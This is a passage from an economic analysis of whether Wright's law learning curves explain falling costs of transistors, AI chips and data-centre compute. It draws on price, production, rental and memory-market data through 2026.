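For transistors, output grows by a factor of 1.06 / 0.68 = 1.56 each year. The exponent is the logarithm of the price fall divided by the logarithm of output growth, or 0.386 / 0.444 = 0.87. The same calculation gives the other two rows.

All three rates are correct, but each applies only to the unit for which it was estimated. Combining the 20 percent rate for chips with the growth in the number of transistors would predict a price fall of 13 percent a year instead of 32 percent. If the 45 percent rate for transistors were applied to chips, it would predict that the price of a chip falls by almost half whenever the cumulative number of chips doubles.

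The high exponent for transistors is also partly a matter of accounting. Revenue equals price times quantity, so if revenue grows at a rate r and the number of transistors at a rate g, on the logarithmic scale, the price falls at the rate g - r. The measured exponent is then

b = (g - r) / g = 1 - r/g

Whenever the number of transistors grows much faster than revenue, the exponent is near 1 and the learning rate is near 50 percent, regardless of why transistors got cheaper. A straight line on Rhines's chart therefore shows that the ratio of r to g has been steady, but not that production made transistors cheaper.

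Changes in what the industry makes also affect the curve. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Rhines reports that memory bits rose from about half of everything the industry made to 99.6 percent in twenty years. The rest were logic gates, the circuits that do the computing. If a logic gate always cost 100 times as much as a memory bit, this change in mix alone would cut the average cost per bit or gate about 36-fold, or 16 percent a year, even if no product got cheaper. A curve for all transistors is now essentially a curve for memory, so it is a poor guide to the cost of processors.

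The long-run bound on AI growth depends heavily on the exponent. If experience is the only cause of falling costs and spending on hardware grows 3 percent a year, the amount of hardware bought can grow about 4.5 percent a year with an exponent of 0.32 and about 25 percent with an exponent of 0.87. Using the higher exponent requires evidence that it measures learning and applies to the hardware AI needs.

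### The slowdown after 2010

Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, breaks the cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = cost per area of working silicon · area per transistor

Each new manufacturing technology shrank the smallest features on a chip by about 30 percent, which halved the area of each transistor. The cost of processing a given area stayed roughly constant over long periods, partly because manufacturers moved to larger wafers. The cost of a transistor therefore falls 21 percent a year if a new technology arrives every three years, and almost 30 percent a year if one arrives every two years, as happened from the mid-1990s.

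Flamm then checked whether prices kept up with this pace, using indexes that compare similar chips over time. The memory ranges below reflect differences between Korean, Japanese and American indexes and between types of memory. The microprocessor figures come from the US producer price index.

| Period | Yearly change in memory prices | Yearly change in microprocessor prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–99 | -33% to -46% | -50% |
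| 1999 to early 2005 | -24% to -32% | -48% |
| 2005–11 | -27% to -38% | -38% until late 2007, then -11% |
| 2011–16 | +2% to -14% | -3% (until early 2015) |

The decline in chip prices slowed greatly. DRAM prices were close to flat from 2011 to 2016, and prices for flash memory, the type used for storage, fell by 6 to 13 percent a year. Flamm also built an index from Intel's price lists, adjusted for each processor's features. The index fell by about 3 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, compared with as much as 73 percent a year around 2000.

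Rhines argues that the learning curve still holds when Moore's law fails, and that prices fall more slowly because each doubling of output takes longer. Slower doubling can't explain flat DRAM prices, because manufacturers kept making DRAM throughout those years, and at any positive learning rate additional production should lower the price. Either they learned less from each doubling, or something else held prices up.

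A memory shortage that began in 2016, according to SemiWiki, may have held prices up in the last year of Flamm's data and made the trend look worse than it was. By 2011 three firms had 80 to 90 percent of DRAM sales, which may have made it easier to keep prices above costs. The decline in memory prices had also slowed before, to 17 percent a year in 1990–95, when trade disputes disrupted the market, and then became faster than ever. A few years of slower decline are therefore weak evidence of a permanent change.

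The evidence on manufacturing costs is stronger, though it conflicts. Intel told investors in 2015 that its cost per transistor was still falling, and its charts imply declines of 13 to 19 percent a year between 2010 and 2014. But Intel had also revised the annual decline it reported for the mid-2000s, from about 30 percent in its 2012 figures to only 12 to 16 percent in its 2015 figures. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from using the actual density of its chips to using a theoretical measure of how densely it could pack transistors.

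Companies that relied on foundries reported worse results. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained that the fall in their manufacturing costs had slowed or stopped. Nvidia and AMD skipped one generation of technology and waited five years for the next. A marketing director at Samsung's foundry business said that the cost per transistor had risen with its 14-nanometre technology, then its newest.

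Flamm suggests that economies of scale could explain why Intel did better. Before making a chip, a manufacturer needs a set of masks, the stencils that carry the chip's pattern. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 in 2001, while a set for 14-nanometre chips cost $10 million to $18 million. The newer masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer for a product that uses 5,000 wafers, but $200 to $360 for one that uses 50,000. An analyst who fits an experience curve would count that saving as learning.

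### Learning from production and learning from research

Most of the long-run fall in the cost of a transistor came from new manufacturing technologies, which depend on research as well as factory experience. In the 1990s, for example, the gap between technologies shortened from three years to two, a change that Wright's law would not have predicted. Flamm attributes this partly to coordination through Sematech, a research consortium formed by American chip makers, which sponsored a shared timetable for developing new equipment and materials.

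Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared chip progress with research effort instead of output. They divided the research spending of the main chip and equipment companies by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Their 2017 working paper reports that this number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the density of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Each researcher's contribution to that growth rate therefore shrank by about 6.8 percent a year. The size of the decline depends on which companies' research they count, and the most conservative measure shows an eightfold fall.

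Davidson and Hadshar used this work in a table of how many times production must double to halve the cost in various industries. Most of their figures are between 1 and 10, but they give 0.2 for Moore's law, citing Bloom and colleagues. If that figure is read as a production curve, one doubling of output halves the cost five times, to 1/32 of the original. This implies a learning rate of 97 percent, far higher than any estimate in the table above.

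The 0.2 is the number of times research effort doubled for each doubling of chip density. Research effort grew about 6.8 percent a year and density about 35 percent, and 6.8 divided by 35 is roughly 0.2. Measuring the same progress against the number of transistors made gives a much larger figure, because that number grew far faster than research effort. In the worked example above, revenue per transistor halves about every 1.2 doublings of output. If research effort grew 6.8 percent a year over the same period, revenue per transistor would halve every 0.18 doublings of research effort.

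A commenter on the essay noticed that 0.2 doublings per halving would imply a 97 percent fall per doubling. The commenter thought about two doublings per halving more plausible, and attributed the speed of Moore's law to how often cumulative output doubles. Davidson and Hadshar state in a footnote that the figure counts cumulative research spending, not units produced. They also call Moore's law an outlier, and their forecast for robots assumes 1 to 5 doublings. But they defend using such figures by assuming that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. For chips, research spending and production have grown at very different rates, so a reader who applied the table's 0.2 to chip production would greatly overestimate the effect of each doubling.

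Research effort and production are nevertheless linked, because sales pay for research. Rhines reports that the chip industry has spent about 14 percent of its revenue on research for more than thirty years. A boom in chip sales could therefore lower costs both by giving factories more experience and by increasing research budgets. The larger budgets would take effect slowly, because research takes years to produce a new manufacturing technology. Bloom and colleagues' results also suggest that each further gain needs more researchers than the last.

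In an informal online exchange in 2025–26, participants discussed whether cumulative investment or calendar time better predicts chip progress. One had a chatbot plot Moore's law up to 2010 against different measures. Yearly revenue and investment fitted poorly, cumulative investment fitted much better, and calendar time fitted slightly better still. Shifting investment by three years to allow for delays made no important difference. Another participant objected that if a very large change in investment would break the trend, a moderate one should at least alter it.

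A quick plot by a chatbot is weak evidence, and Sahal's algebra implies that the two fits will be almost equally good whenever investment grows steadily. The years after 2010 might have settled the question, because investment and progress both slowed. The participant who made the plot expected cumulative investment to fit those years better, but suspected that companies had invested less because Moore's law was failing. If so, slower progress caused the drop in investment, and the better fit would not show that spending more on chips makes them improve faster.

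## Price and cost trends for AI chips

Quarterly sales estimates for AI chips start only in 2022, while data on transistors go back to the 1950s. The AI chip record is too short to measure a learning rate directly, so the available estimates compare growth in price-performance (operations per second per dollar) with growth in the amount of computing power produced.

### How fast price-performance has improved

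In studies from 2022 and 2023, the research organization Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled roughly every two to two and a half years, a gain of 32 to 41 percent a year. It takes most chip speeds from manufacturers' datasheets and fills in release prices from sources such as news coverage and price archives. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s.

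Nvidia's flagship chips improved faster than that. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar. Doubling every 2.5 years would have produced about a fivefold gain over those six years. Part of the difference probably comes from newer chips working with shorter, less precise numbers.

Comparing chips by release date gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a bestseller. Epoch's newest measure weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it:

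price-performance in a quarter = combined performance of all AI chips sold / total spent on them

Epoch AI calculated price-performance for each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, using 24 chips. After adjusting for inflation, it grew by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year, or a doubling time of 2.3 to 1.4 years. That interval includes the faster of the older estimates but not the slower. This is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because the methods differ and the new series covers only three years.

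Progress in those three years was also uneven. Price-performance grew only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. For the chips customers bought in each calendar year, it rose 23 percent from 2023 to 2024 and 91 percent from 2024 to 2025. Because of this jump, the estimated yearly rate for the whole period depends on how one fits the trend line. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain, or about 40 percent a year.

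The average also changes when buyers choose different chips. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025 but only $0.2 billion in the third, after the United States extended its export controls to the H20. Without the H20, the first quarter's average would have been about 9 percent higher, so some of the later improvement came from the fall in H20 sales.

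Training costs provide a rough check over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. A dollar therefore bought about 43 percent more training compute each year, or twice as much roughly every two years. This check isn't fully independent, because estimates of training costs usually rely on chip prices too.

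### Shorter numbers and specialized circuits

A chip can store a number in 32 bits, or less precisely in 16, 8 or 4. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations a chip can do per second. AI developers have learned to make their models work with less precise numbers, and common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, so it can make a chip about eight times faster even if the transistors don't improve.

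Chip designers also added tensor cores, circuits that specialize in multiplying grids of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their computing time on this operation. General-purpose circuits can do the same work, but they use more chip area and energy.

Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance per chip, measured in 16-bit operations, rose 36 percent a year, and that tensor cores and AI number formats provided further improvements. Epoch AI estimates that raw machine learning performance has grown about 60 percent a year since 2015. Dividing 1.6 by 1.36 suggests that tensor cores and the new formats added around 18 percent a year, or about fivefold over a decade. The two figures may cover different periods and chips, so this split is approximate.

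The gains from shorter numbers can't continue for long. Four bits can represent only sixteen different values, and Epoch sees little or no room to go lower. A forecaster who extends the 60 percent trend is therefore assuming that engineers will find something else that helps as much.

This problem affects Epoch's 49 percent figure less, because Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does two quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score as one that does one quadrillion on 16-bit numbers. A developer who switched from 16 bits to 8 during these years gained more per dollar than the 49 percent trend implies, but could make that switch only once.

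### Capacity for agents

A datasheet gives a chip's peak speed, which assumes that the arithmetic circuits never wait for data. When a chip runs a language model, they often wait while the chip reads the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each and the memory delivers 3 trillion bytes a second. The chip can then read the whole model 30 times a second, so with one user it can produce about 30 tokens a second, even if its arithmetic circuits could handle 2,000.

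Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip produces a token for every user each time it reads the model. But the chip also has to store and reread the text accumulated in each user's task. Memory matters especially for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, because they accumulate a lot of text.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on inference (running a trained model) with an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combines this index with chip sales. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore support about 77 percent more agent work than a year earlier.

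This comparison weakens any argument that growth in operations per second limits growth in AI work. Better hardware, without better software, raised the limit on agents' work much faster than growth in operations per second suggests. But the result covers one year and one kind of work, and the gap can't widen at this rate forever, because arithmetic becomes the limit again once memory and communication catch up with the arithmetic circuits.

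### An implied learning exponent

As with transistors, the exponent for AI chips is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor of price-performance divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor of cumulative production. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and is a reasonable stand-in for cumulative production as long as most of the chips remain in use. If price-performance doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1.41 each year, so the exponent is 0.347 / 1.194 = 0.29, which corresponds to a learning rate of 18 percent. The table repeats the calculation with other figures.

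| Growth in price-performance | Yearly growth in cumulative production | Exponent b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2.5 years (32% a year) | 3.3-fold | 0.23 | 15% |
| Doubling every 2 years (41% a year) | 3.3-fold | 0.29 | 18% |
| 49% a year (newest estimate) | 3.3-fold | 0.33 | 21% |
| 36% a year (low end of its range) | 3.3-fold | 0.26 | 16% |
| 66% a year (high end of its range) | 3.3-fold | 0.42 | 25% |
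| 49% a year | 2.5-fold | 0.44 | 26% |
| 23% a year (2023 to 2024 only) | 3.3-fold | 0.17 | 11% |
| 91% a year (2024 to 2025 only) | 3.3-fold | 0.54 | 31% |

Most of these rates are close to the 20 percent that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. But rates for single years range from 11 to 31 percent, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The high rate in 2025 came from customers buying Nvidia's new generation of chips, not from faster learning.

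The exponent would be the same, by Sahal's algebra, if chips improved purely with time. In that case, the learning rate would appear to rise when production growth slowed, as in the sixth row. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, slower than the average since 2022, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is now growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in cumulative production slows to that pace while price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the apparent learning rate rises from 21 to 26 percent. If experience caused only about half of the improvement, as the wartime records suggest for other products, the exponent in the third row would shrink to 0.17 and the learning rate to 11 percent.

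As with transistors, the learning rate depends on the unit counted. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent in one quarter of 2026 while their total computing power doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful. Counting chips instead of operations would show no learning, because the price of a flagship chip has risen about sixfold since 2016. Counting agent work would give a higher learning rate than counting operations. If price-performance grew 49 percent during Li's year, the exponent would be 0.42 for compute and 0.64 for agent work, or learning rates of 25 and 36 percent.

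It is also unclear which production counts as experience. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, also makes smartphone chips, and its engineers presumably learn from both. If the relevant total includes phone chips and grows only 50 percent a year, the same 49 percent improvement gives an exponent of almost 1 and a learning rate of about 49 percent. AI orders would make up only part of that total, so the high learning rate would not mean that they have a strong effect on prices.

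A single design gives a cleaner test and is closer to what Wright studied. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 250,000 H100 and H200 chips by mid-2023 and about 3.6 million by the end of 2024, nearly four doublings. (The H200 is an H100 with more memory.) Epoch's price-performance study uses an H100 price of $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025. After inflation, the price fell about 17 percent, or 5 percent per doubling. Nvidia may have kept some of the savings in production costs, and the prices are themselves estimates. Even so, the improvement is much smaller than in the overall trend, so most of the improvement for buyers came from new designs.

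*Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (Downing 2022), published by the American investment firm ARK Invest, estimates a much higher learning rate, with cost falling 37.5 percent for each doubling of cumulative production. The estimate is based on five Nvidia chips, and ARK had to approximate their prices and production volumes. ARK's performance score rises 15-fold from the fourth chip to the fifth, the H100, so much of the result depends on how ARK scored that chip.

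If experience causes all of the improvement, none of the exponents in the table loosens the long-run bound much. If spending on AI hardware grew 3 percent a year, purchases of compute could then grow only about 4 to 7 percent a year.

### What chips cost to make and what they sell for

Wright's law is about the cost of production, but Epoch's figures for Nvidia are sale prices, which also include Nvidia's profit margin. Companies don't publish the production cost of each chip, so outsiders can't track it very precisely from year to year.

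Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners instead of a sale price, which makes the comparison indirect. The figures below are for the last quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Designer | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | Sale price |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 1.76 | Sale price |
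| GB300 | Nvidia | 2.33 | Sale price |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 4.38 | Procurement cost |
| TPU v6e | Google | 5.88 | Procurement cost |

Google gets about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as an Nvidia customer gets from a GB300. If the two chips cost the same to make per unit of performance, Nvidia's margin would have to be at least 60 percent to explain the gap, and higher still because Google's cost includes its partner's margin. This estimate is crude, since the designs differ and peak performance isn't the same as useful performance.

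As with memory chips, a shrinking margin can look like learning. If a chip costs $8,000 to make and sells for $32,000, the margin is 75 percent. If competition then cuts the margin to 50 percent, the price falls to $16,000 and price-performance doubles, although the chip costs just as much to make. If the fall took two years while capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, the calculation above would give a learning rate of 18 percent. Rising margins would instead hide real savings in production.

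Average price-performance can also rise when buyers switch chips. If customers who buy only GB300s moved a tenth of their spending to TPUs at Google's procurement cost, the average would rise by 15 percent. But part of this gain would come from measuring GB300s by sale price and TPUs by procurement cost, and Epoch warns that its method overstates the price-performance of Google's and Amazon's chips. Google has begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who will probably pay more than Google does.

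Even the sale price of a well-known chip is uncertain. Epoch's overview gives $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, its price-performance study uses $30,000 for 2023, and its chip sales data are based on an assumed price of $25,000, while Downing estimated $19,500. The highest figure is 74 percent above the lowest, which is about as much as price-performance improves in 17 months at 49 percent a year. Large customers negotiate their own prices, so there may be no single correct figure.

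### Rental prices in 2026

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. Over a chip's working life, the rent has to cover the cost of the chip, its server, electricity and the building, plus the owner's profit. In the short run, however, rent depends on supply and demand.

Rents on older chips normally fall as better ones arrive, because customers can get more work per dollar from the new ones. If work per dollar rises 49 percent a year and other costs fall in step, the rent on an H100 should drop by about a quarter in nine months. In one market series, rents instead rose between January and October 2026, by about 35 percent for the H100 and 160 percent for the H200. By October, the H100's rent was therefore about 80 percent higher than if it had followed the price-performance trend since January.

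The H200 figure may be unreliable. The H200 has the same computing circuits as the H100, so customers who don't need the extra memory can switch to the H100 when the price gap gets too wide. Memory may have become valuable enough to explain part of the difference, but if the series includes few H200 rentals, a handful of contracts could also have made it jump.

Measures of rental prices differ even for the same chip in the same week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two of them for mid-October.

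| | Transaction index | Advertised rates |
|---|---|---|
| Price per H100-hour | $2.74 | $3.53 |
| What it records | Completed rentals at neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in AI chips | On-demand prices that providers list |
| Method | Larger rentals count for more; the publisher adjusts extreme values | Median of 36 listings from 34 providers |
| Period | As of October 16 | October 12–18, preliminary |

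The advertised price is 29 percent higher than the transaction index. A customer who wants a chip immediately and for a short time generally pays more than one who commits to thousands of chips for a year. The transaction index also gives large rentals extra weight, so any bulk discounts lower it. Providers can advertise rates that nobody pays, and completed rentals may reflect terms that new customers can no longer get.

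These differences make it risky to calculate a trend from prices in different series. Switching from the transaction index one month to advertised rates the next would show a 29 percent rise even if the market had not changed. The trend also depends on the period chosen, as the transaction index had fallen 1.8 percent over the previous week but risen 4.6 percent over the previous 30 days.

An H100 rented around the clock at $2.74 an hour earns about $24,000 a year, close to the $26,000 that Epoch uses as the chip's purchase price in 2025. The owner has to cover electricity and many other costs from that income. Still, this is a high return for a chip that first shipped in 2022, and a sign of how scarce AI chips had become.

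### Shortages and the cost curve

The price of renting AI chips can rise while the cost of making them falls. If customers double their spending on rented chips in a year when available capacity grows by only 50%, the average hourly price rises by a third. Something like this was probably happening in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of capacity to produce them.

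The rise in rents is therefore poor evidence against Wright's law. A rise in production costs would be stronger evidence, as would prices that stayed high long after supply had caught up with demand. But even production costs can be misleading during a shortage. When memory makers raise their prices, an AI chip costs Nvidia more to produce, even if the memory makers' own costs have not changed.

Epoch's 49 percent figure is inconclusive because the series ends in 2025, before chip rental prices rose. The series also assigns most chips a single price for their entire sales run, so it would not show an increase if Nvidia had raised a chip's price partway through.

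A shortage does affect how fast AI can grow in the short run. The short-run bound assumes that buyers can get as much compute as they can pay for at the current price. When factories can't keep up with demand, extra spending partly raises prices instead of buying more compute. In the example above, doubling the budget for rented chips buys only 50 percent more compute. AI activity may therefore grow more slowly than budgets and production costs would allow.

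High rents also give chip owners and manufacturers more money and more reason to expand. Customers were willing to pay more in 2026 for a four-year-old chip, presumably because the work it did was worth at least that much to them. This supports one part of the case for accelerating growth, that AI can earn enough to pay for more hardware, but it isn't evidence that making more hardware will lower its cost, which is the other part.

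## Energy, memory, buildings and physical limits

An AI chip needs memory, a server, cables to other servers, a building, cooling and electricity. Buyers of compute pay for all of these, either directly or through rental prices. Wright's law could therefore hold perfectly for processors and still give a poor forecast of the cost of compute.

### What an AI data centre costs

A typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to figures from May 2026 in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The total is about $8.5 billion a year when the up-front cost is spread over the working life of each part and the cost of capital is included. Servers account for 60 percent of that annual total.

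The other shares below are back-calculated from Epoch AI's inputs and could be off by a few percentage points. Epoch counts about 24 percent of the price of servers and networking as a cost each year, but only 13 percent of the price of the building, because the building lasts longer. It assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that average use is 71 percent, and that cooling and losses add another 14 percent.

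| Part | Up-front cost | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips and memory | $21 billion | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | none | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Staff, maintenance, taxes and the rest | none | $0.3 billion | 4% |

Epoch AI separately estimates that the largest AI sites also cost $14 billion per gigawatt excluding computing hardware, but it puts the hardware at $30 billion. The manufacturer Foxconn expects data centers with Nvidia's next generation of chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt in total, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

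The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the hardware stays useful. Epoch's total rises to about $13 billion a year if servers and networking last only three years, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Doubling the price of electricity would add only $0.6 billion. Rapid progress in chips adds to the yearly cost by making installed chips obsolete sooner.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier breakdown of the cost of the hardware and energy used to train leading models released up to 2023. It attributes 44 percent of the cost to AI chips, 29 percent to the rest of the server, 17 percent to connections between servers and 9 percent to energy. The breakdown excludes buildings.

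The foundries that make the processors receive only 2.5 to 3 percent of the capital cost of a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to estimates by the brokerage Bernstein summarized in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. If TSMC halved its costs and every customer passed on the saving, the data centre would be about 1.5 percent cheaper. Better manufacturing lowers the cost of compute mainly by fitting more computing power into each chip.

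### How a total with fast and slow parts behaves

Suppose chips make up 60 percent of the cost of compute and get 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, while everything else gets only 3 percent cheaper. The total is the sum of two Wright's law curves:

total cost = 60 · X^(-0.322) + 40 · X^(-0.044)

Cumulative production X equals 1 at the start.

| Doublings | Chips | Everything else | Total | Share of everything else | Fall in total at the next doubling |
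|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 40% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 19.7 | 34.3 | 54.0 | 64% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 29.5 | 35.9 | 82% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 21.8 | 22.4 | 97% | 3.5% |

The slow part becomes the larger one after just over two doublings, and the total's learning rate keeps falling towards the slow part's 3 percent. A forecaster who measured 13.2 percent at the start and assumed it would continue would predict a cost of 24 after ten doublings, which is a third too low.

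This tightens the short-run limit on AI growth. If cumulative production grows 3.3-fold a year, a fixed budget at first buys 28 percent more compute each year. After ten doublings of cumulative production, which would take less than six years, it buys only 11 percent more each year.

AI data centres have not followed this pattern so far. The world's AI computing capacity doubled about five times from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, which in the example would cut the share of chips from 60 to 36 percent, but the actual share of servers hasn't shrunk. Excluding buildings, staff and maintenance, servers make up about 80 percent of the cost in Epoch's breakdown, compared with 73 percent in the older one from Cottier and colleagues. Energy is 9 percent in both.

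The likely reason is that data-centre owners pay for buildings and electricity by the watt, and newer chips do more work per watt:

building cost per unit of compute = building cost per watt / operations per joule

A joule is the energy that one watt supplies in one second. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a finding that the number of operations GPUs do per joule doubled about every 2.7 years over a decade and a half, which is growth of 29 percent a year. At that pace, the cost of buildings per unit of compute falls by 23 percent a year even if builders learn nothing. With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, that fall is equivalent to a learning rate of about 14 percent.

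With 14 percent instead of 3 percent in the example, the total after ten doublings is about 15 instead of 36. Whether buildings and power come to dominate the cost of compute therefore depends more on how long chips keep getting more efficient than on construction firms.

In Epoch's breakdown, electricity and the whole building together make up only 28 percent of a data centre's cost. *Cost of Power in Large-Scale Data Centers*, an older paper, forecast a much larger share, arguing that power, together with the equipment to distribute it and remove the heat, did or soon would cost more than everything else in a data centre. AI chips are expensive relative to the power they use. An H100 costs around $30,000 and draws 700 watts.

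### The precedent of coal power

Coal-fired electricity has a much longer record and combines a fuel with equipment that engineers can improve. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006 and splits it into fuel, construction, and operation and maintenance.

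The total cost of generating electricity from coal fell by 90 percent between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57 percent by 2006. The first coal plants converted less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. By the 1960s the average plant converted about a third, and that improvement accounts for 55 percent of the fall in cost. Running plants for more hours of the year accounts for another 26 percent. The cost of construction per unit of capacity fell to about a fifth of what it had been, but this explains only 12 percent of the fall.

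The price of coal itself fluctuated for over a century without a clear trend. McNerney and colleagues could not distinguish it statistically from a random walk, a series in which each change is unpredictable. They suggest this is because speculators would trade on any predictable rise or fall in the price until the pattern disappeared. Data centre owners also buy electricity as a commodity, so there is little reason to expect its price to follow a learning curve of its own.

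The decline ended because efficiency stopped improving around 1960 and construction costs doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls. Higher construction costs account for 88 percent of the rise in total cost from 1970 to 2006. Coal prices also pushed costs up sharply in the 1970s, but they did not end the decline. McNerney and colleagues argue that the price of coal sets a floor on costs, but this is a projection of what would happen if construction became cheaper again.

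Efficiency also stalled before it reached the physical limit. The steam cycle in a typical plant could in theory convert about 46 percent of the heat, but the American average stayed at 32 to 34 percent. Utilities in Europe and Japan kept improving their plants, but in the United States the fuel savings apparently did not justify the more expensive equipment. Long before they reach physical limits, chip designers could also have to decide whether further efficiency gains justify the expense.

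The comparison with AI has an important weakness, because fuel usually made up 50 to 65 percent of the cost of coal power, whereas electricity is about 7 percent of the cost of an AI data centre. Energy costs limited how far the cost of coal power could fall, but they are still far below the present cost of compute.

### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Memory has become the largest expense in manufacturing an AI chip. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, while the processor's share stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Nvidia charges much more for a chip than its components cost, so memory is a smaller share of the selling price.

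Part of the increase came from chips carrying more memory. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Buyers get something useful for that money, because memory often limits how fast a chip can run a language model.

Since late 2025, however, memory has also become far more expensive per bit. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025, with a further increase of about 270 percent to follow. Together, the two increases would make server DRAM about six times as expensive. Forecasts and supplier signals for each quarter of 2026 also indicate rising prices, although they cover slightly different groups of products.

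| Quarter of 2026 | Expected rise in DRAM contract or selling prices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First | 55–60% | TrendForce |
| Second | 58–63% | TrendForce |
| Third | About 30% | Suppliers, according to Digitimes |
| Fourth | 10–15% | TrendForce |

The first figure comes from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, the second from its *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), and the third from Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026). Compounded at their midpoints, the four rises multiply the price by 3.7.

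Revenue figures confirm that memory prices rose steeply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier. For flash memory, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) reports about 400 percent more revenue from only 14 percent more bits, so the average price per bit rose to about 4.4 times its earlier level (5 ÷ 1.14).

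Under Wright's law, the cost of making a bit should have fallen slightly over that year, so nearly all of the price increase was probably profit for the memory makers. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make over 90 percent of the world's DRAM. A new factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production, so shortages could last through at least 2027, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

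TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly during 2027. The quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further increase of 8 to 31 percent over that year, with no fall. The same article gives a price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the next version of HBM in 2027. At those prices, as much memory as a B300 has would cost $6,900 to $12,700. For comparison, Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole H100 cost about $5,300 to manufacture.

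The most dramatic forecast, in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), is that memory will account for 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by half in 2027. If total spending is 100 in 2026, it would be 150 in 2027, and spending on everything except memory would fall from 53 to 48. The forecast deserves some doubt because it implies that cloud companies would spend less on processors, networking and buildings combined in the middle of a construction boom.

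In Bernstein's breakdown, memory makers receive only 3 to 4 percent of a data centre's capital cost. Even if memory prices rose sixfold, that share would be at most about 20 percent, so Bernstein and TrendForce can't be measuring the same thing. The TrendForce figure may include memory for ordinary servers and memory that cloud companies stockpile.

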